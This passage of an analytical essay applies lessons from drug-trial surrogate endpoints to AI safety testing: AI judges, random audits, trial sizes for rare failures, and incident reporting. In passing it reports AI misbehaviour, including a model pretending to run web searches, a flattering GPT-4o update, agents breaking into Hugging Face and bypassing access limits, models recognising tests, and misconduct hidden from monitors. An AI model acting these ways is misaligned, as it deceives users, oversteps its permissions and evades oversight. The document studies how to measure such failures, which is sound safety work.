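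Dean and colleagues therefore propose following some treated patients until their outcomes are known and using the model's errors on them to correct the estimate. Suppose the model predicts that 9% of treated patients will develop heart failure, but 11% of the 400 patients followed do. The correction adds two percentage points, with a margin of error of about three. For rare outcomes, such as death in a fairly healthy group, researchers would again need to follow thousands of people.

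AI carries less risk when it only automates a measurement that doctors already make. The FDA has accepted a tool, AIM-MASH, that scores liver biopsies in trials of a fatty liver disease. If the tool reads biopsies as well as a pathologist, its score is as good a surrogate as the pathologist's, though both scores are stand-ins for liver failure and death.

Another approach is to combine several markers into one score. In *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*, Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026) point out that a score can match a treatment's average effect without being a good surrogate. If a drug lowers a marker by 10 units and deaths by 2 percentage points, multiplying the marker by 0.2 gives a perfect match, even if the marker has nothing to do with survival. They therefore look for a score that matches the treatment's effect in many different kinds of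 patient. In their experiments, this score predicted the real effect better than established methods did. But they also show that no such score can be fully reliable if the treatment affects the outcome by a route that none of the markers capture.

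## Outcome tests for AI safety measures

Researchers trust a medical marker most when treatments' effects on it have matched their effects on deaths across many trials. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) applies the same standard to ask when a better test score alone justifies releasing a change to an AI product. Schultzberg works at Spotify and writes about commercial outcomes, but the method would also suit safety measures.

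### When a test score is enough

This analysis compares past changes to a product, such as a new prompt or a different model, rather than medical trials. For each change, the company needs the effect on the test score and, from a randomised comparison of real users, the effect on the outcome. In Schultzberg's main example, an AI agent answers customers' questions. The score is the share of sample replies that an AI judge marks as correct. The outcome is the share of customers whose problem is solved without a human taking over and who don't come back within seven days.

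Developers usually check whether the judge agrees with human raters. That doesn't tell them whether a change that raises the score will also solve more customers' problems. For that, the company uses its past changes to estimate how likely a new change is to help, given its score. If it accepts a 10% risk of error, it then follows three rules:

- Release the change if the chance that it fails to help is at most 10%.
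- Reject it if the chance that it helps is at most 10%.
- Otherwise, run a live randomised test.

The example assumes that the true effects on score and outcome have an R² of 0.6. The table shows how the rules would then apply to different scores.

| Change in test score | Expected change in problems solved (percentage points) | Chance that the change fails to help | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
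| −4 points | −0.37 | 96% | Reject |
| 0 | about 0 | 49% | Live test |
| +1 point | +0.10 | 33% | Live test |
| +2 points | +0.19 | 19% | Live test |
| +4 points | +0.38 | 4% | Release |

The company would release changes that score above +2.94 and reject those below −3.02. That settles about a fifth of its decisions. The rest still need a live test, even though the score is a fairly good surrogate.

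Random error can make a good test look useless. In the example, 80% of the variation in measured scores reflects real differences between changes and 20% is error. For the outcome, each share is 50%. The R² that the company would calculate from its records is therefore

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

The company knows roughly how large these errors are, so it can subtract their variance and recover a value close to 0.6. But it needs a long history of past changes to do this. In simulations with 200 changes and a 5% limit on bad releases, the rate averaged 3%, but 13% of the simulated companies exceeded the limit.

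The method also assumes that the next change resembles the earlier ones, an assumption that failed for torcetrapib. In one simulation, a fifth of the changes followed a weaker relationship and nobody could tell which ones. The company then made bad releases 26% of the time instead of the intended 10%.

Many companies may not have a usable history. *Closing the Auto-Research Loop* (2026) describes a search-ranking team whose live tests combine many changes, so nobody can isolate the effect of each one. OpenAI's GPT-4o update had the same problem.

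### A judge that treats two versions differently

An AI judge makes mistakes, and these do little damage if it makes them equally often on the old and new versions. If it doesn't, a real improvement can look like a decline. Suppose the old version answers 63% of requests correctly and the new one 65%. The judge passes 90% of the old version's correct answers but only 87% of the new version's, and wrongly passes 5% of the incorrect answers from each. The scores are

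- old version: 0.90 × 63% + 0.05 × 37% = 58.55%
- new version: 0.87 × 65% + 0.05 × 35% = 58.30%

The gain of 2 points is now measured as a loss of 0.25 points. Adding test questions would only make this wrong result more precise. If the judge had passed 90% of correct answers from both versions, the result would still have been a gain, though a smaller one of 1.7 points.

The error can also favour a worse version. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, human judges accepted more wrong answers from a model after it was trained on approval. Some AI judges also favour their own outputs. Schultzberg proposes having people label a sample of outputs from both versions to find out how often the judge errs on each. This works only if those people have enough time and expertise to avoid the same mistakes.

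### Random audits after release

Once a company starts releasing high-scoring changes without a live test, it stops learning whether high scores still lead to better outcomes. Schultzberg simulated a company where large score gains suddenly became a much poorer sign of benefit to users. After that, 31% of the changes it released on their scores alone failed to help, against a promised limit of 10%. The company still ran live tests on changes with middling scores, but monitoring those tests revealed the problem in only 1.7% of simulations.

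The remedy is to audit, with live tests, a random sample of the changes that the company would otherwise release because of their scores. The company discovered the problem in 96% of simulations when it audited 40% of these changes. The sample has to be random because staff who choose what to audit may avoid the changes they are proud of. An audit doesn't have to delay a release, since most users can get the new version immediately while a small group keeps the old one.

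### The headline experiment

The only real data in the paper come from Upworthy, a website that randomly showed readers different headlines for the same article and counted clicks. Schultzberg had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rate how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. After exclusions, 183 pairs of headlines remained.

The ratings hardly predicted clicks (R² 0.02 after correction for random error). A new headline would have had to rate 134 points higher than the old one to justify using it without a live test, which is impossible on a 100-point scale. The method therefore sent all 183 changes to a live test.

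This result is weak evidence about AI judges in general. A clear headline can give readers less reason to click, and Schultzberg used this mismatch to show that the method does not approve changes based on an irrelevant score. The data also concern product performance rather than safety. A safety version would need to use harm as its outcome, because a test based on a score that perfectly predicted users' ratings would probably have approved the flattering GPT-4o update.

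### Which harms can be counted

Three kinds of event come closest to a hard outcome for AI:

- **Incidents**, such as a break-in or a deleted database, that the affected organisation confirms.
- **Confirmed harm to users**, such as an injury or financial loss after bad advice.
- **Unauthorised actions per million runs**, where a run is one task from start to finish. A company can count these from its own logs, because it knows what the system had permission to do.

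Unauthorised actions are the easiest outcome to count, but most of them hurt nobody, so they are partly a surrogate for incidents. Harm to users matters more but is hard to attribute to the AI, since people also make bad decisions without it. A randomised trial can avoid this problem by counting every hospital admission in both groups, so that nobody has to decide which ones the AI caused. Medical trials that measure all-cause mortality avoid it in the same way.

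Researchers should also agree on a scale of severity before they count harms. Yu and colleagues found that only 14 of the 36 safety benchmarks that distinguish levels of harm gave a principled reason for their levels.

OpenAI already compares predicted misbehaviour with what happens in use. To forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations with the new model. Across three models, their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was the pretended web searches described earlier, which were 21 times as common in real use as forecast. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that rates would stay the same as for the previous model, but they were more accurate than that assumption for behaviour whose rate changed substantially.

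OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the method as an addition to the company's other safety checks. Outside researchers can try something similar with public conversations, but less accurately. When OpenAI tested this on WildChat, a public collection, 95% of the rates it measured were within a factor of about 11 of the real rates. An estimate of 10 cases per 100,000 could therefore mean a real rate anywhere from about 1 to 110.

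These studies count what an AI grader labels as misbehaviour, not confirmed harm, and they have no comparison group. OpenAI's live test of the GPT-4o update had a comparison group, but it measured ratings and usage. A company could randomly assign users to the current safeguard or a new one, then count confirmed harm in each group. Some companies may have done this without publishing the results.

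Staged releases are a more familiar precaution. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends giving a new version to gradually more users and withdrawing it automatically if warning signs appear, such as leaked data or unusual use of tools. This limits the damage from common faults but is poor at detecting rare ones. If a change doubled serious failures from 1 to 2 per 100,000 runs, a first stage of 100,000 runs would still show none about one time in seven. A staged release becomes a randomised trial only if the company chooses at random who gets the new version first and compares them with the users still waiting.

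### How many runs a trial needs

A system that has never failed may still have a substantial failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent runs is about e^(−np). That chance falls to 5% when np is 3, so after n runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about

3/n

*Building Effective Safety Guardrails in AI Education Tools* (2025) describes how the makers of Aila, a lesson-planning tool, further tested its filters using 45,000 lessons that people had created after its launch. They found cases they had not planned for, such as lessons about events more recent than the model's training data. But even if all 45,000 lessons had been harmless, the true rate of harmful ones could have been as high as 1 in 15,000.

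A large company can set a much tighter upper bound. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months, and that no real conversation set off the most severe alert. If there were 30 million runs, the upper bound is one such alert in 10 million. The bound on actual events is higher, because the monitor can miss some. If it misses half, the bound is one in 5 million. OpenAI says the monitor flagged every case that employees had separately reported, but this is weak reassurance, since employees and the monitor could both miss well-hidden misconduct.

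Showing that a new safeguard is better takes more data. The formula used earlier for trials that count deaths gives these numbers for 80% power:

| Failure rate with the current safeguard | Runs per group to detect a halving | Expected failures, current and new |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47,000 | 47 and 24 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.7 million | 47 and 24 |
| 1 in 10 million | 470 million | 47 and 24 |

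Detecting a given proportional change in the failure rate takes the same number of failures however rare they are, so rarer failures require more runs. Detecting harm takes fewer runs than detecting an equally large benefit. If a safeguard doubled the failure rate from 1 to 2 in 100,000, a trial would need about 2.4 million runs per group to detect it.

A company whose own staff generate tens of millions of runs in five months could conduct a trial with two groups of 4.7 million runs, but most outside researchers could not. The trial could need even more runs, because runs by the same customer tend to be similar. The usual correction multiplies the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per customer and ρ is the correlation between them. With 100 runs per customer and a correlation of only 0.01, the trial would need about twice as many runs.

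Someone must also check the monitor's alerts. If the monitor wrongly flags 1 harmless run in 10,000, each group of 4.7 million runs will produce about 470 false alerts alongside at most 47 real failures. Reviewers can check that many, but they must not know which safeguard each run had.

Testing only risky conversations would make the trial much smaller. Suppose software can pick out the riskiest 1% of conversations, and 90% of failures occur in them. If the overall failure rate is 1 in 100,000, the rate within that 1% is about 1 in 1,100, and 52,000 conversations per group are enough to detect a halving. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar approach for rare failures in their simulations. However, the smaller trial would miss any new harm that the safeguard caused in the other 99% of conversations.

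### How AI trials differ from drug trials

#### Obstacles

Researchers cannot test for the worst outcomes this way. A drug trial may need dozens of deaths to reach a conclusion, but nobody would run an AI trial that needed even one catastrophe. Researchers can count lesser events that might precede one, such as an agent bypassing its access limits, but these are surrogates too. A system could also behave well in millions of ordinary runs and then misuse a rare opportunity that none of those runs offered. Simulations may also be too small to catch failures that do occur in ordinary use. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

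Researchers can plant faults in a model and see whether a safeguard catches them. That would at least test the safeguard on dangerous behaviour without real danger. But success on planted faults may not carry over to faults that arise in training, as Wen and colleagues found with their detector.

AI models also change faster than drugs. A drug stays the same throughout a four-year trial, but a company may replace its model within months, and the trial's result may not apply to the new one. Even a single model's behaviour changes while it is in use. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of the typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during one model's time in use than between one model and the next, perhaps partly because OpenAI kept adjusting the models' instructions. Comparing rates before and after a new safeguard would therefore be unreliable. The groups with and without the safeguard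 have to run at the same time, and the trial should take weeks rather than years.

Consent is also harder to obtain than in a drug trial, where patients agree to take part and bear most of the risk themselves. An AI agent with a weak safeguard can harm people who never used it, as happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It would be wrong to remove a safeguard that clearly works just to have a comparison group. Comparing the current safeguard with a promising replacement is easier to justify, because nobody yet knows which is better. In CAST, heart attack survivors given a placebo died less often than those given the drugs, although doctors had objected to using a placebo.

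A model may also recognise that it is being tested. A trial in ordinary use largely avoids this problem because the requests are real. Replaying real conversations works almost as well. When Williams and colleagues asked a model whether finished conversations came from a test, it labelled 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, about the same share as for real ones.

Agents are harder to simulate because they use files and websites that may have changed, and letting an untested agent act on live systems could cause the harm being tested for. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the results of the agent's actions, giving it a copy of the original code, records of earlier results and read-only access to some services. A model asked to tell real runs from simulated ones mistook the simulated run for the real one in 49.5% of pairs, about what guessing would give,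 compared with 11.6% when the simulator lacked these resources. But they had spent eight rounds improving both the simulation and the model that judged it, so a different judge might find flaws that this one missed.

#### Advantages

Researchers can give the same request to a model with and without a safeguard, which is impossible with a patient and a drug. Suppose a company replays a million conversations both ways, and the safeguard prevents 12 failures and causes 8 new ones. The net improvement is small and could be due to chance, but researchers can read all eight new failures and look for a common cause. In a drug trial, nobody could have said which patients the treatment killed and which would have died anyway. (A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so each conversation needs several replays before anyone blames the safeguard.)

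Replays also take few resources, so researchers can keep testing variations until they find which part of a safeguard does harm. They can examine the model's written reasoning and internal activity too, though neither fully records why it acted. But replays usually stop at the model's next answer, so they don't show whether the user followed bad advice. They can help researchers choose which safeguards to test in a trial, but they cannot replace the trial.

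### Proposals for better evidence

*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI developers should learn from how drugs, cars and aircraft are tested. It proposes tests that reflect real use, monitoring after release, and regular updates to the tests based on what the monitoring finds. It cites a December 2023 count in which fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations considered how people interact with the AI. For example, a test may show that AI-written code works, but people may misunderstand and misuse the code in practice. Developers could then add a test of how easy the code is to read.

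Unlike monitoring, better tests before release would yield only better surrogates, not outcome data. Even the existing tests can be expensive. Weidinger and colleagues report that running one large set of tests on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and took 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips for the rest.

Another proposal is to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. Whether this produces outcome data depends on what they are allowed to see and publish. Evaluators who only repeat the company's safety tests can catch mistakes or dishonesty, but they still measure a surrogate. Evaluators with access to usage logs and incident reports could confirm how often harm occurred and in how many runs. They could also do the job of CAST's monitoring board, which changed the design before the trial began and recommended stopping two of the drugs when deaths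 rose.

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and railways already write them. A safety case doesn't produce outcome data, but it can show which data are missing. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) makes a related argument by estimating how much harm from cyberattacks the most advanced models would add with different kinds of access. Under its June 2026 assumptions, the added harm exceeds the proposed limit if the public has access, and is clearly below it only if use is restricted to the company itself. Access for vetted customers might be acceptable if independent audits showed that the safeguards worked well enough.

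Such estimates depend heavily on how well the safeguards work. If a filter blocks 90% of attacks instead of an assumed 99%, ten times as many get through. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* describes its figures as illustrative and calls for audited data to replace the assumed values. A randomised trial of the filter could supply some of those data.

Incident reporting is the most direct way to collect hard outcomes across many companies. Weidinger and colleagues point to the American system for reporting vaccine side effects, which helped researchers discover that COVID-19 vaccines could cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Officials then issued a warning and changed the dosage advice for the most affected group, males aged 12 to 17.

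Reports work well for events like this, which are unusual enough to attract attention, but they are much worse at revealing an increase in something common. Doctors did not notice the extra deaths from encainide and flecainide, because many heart attack survivors die anyway. Incident reports would likely reveal an AI agent that broke into another company, but not a chatbot that slightly increased the frequency of bad medical decisions. Calculating incident rates from reports would also require companies to disclose how many runs took place and which safeguards were in use at the time.
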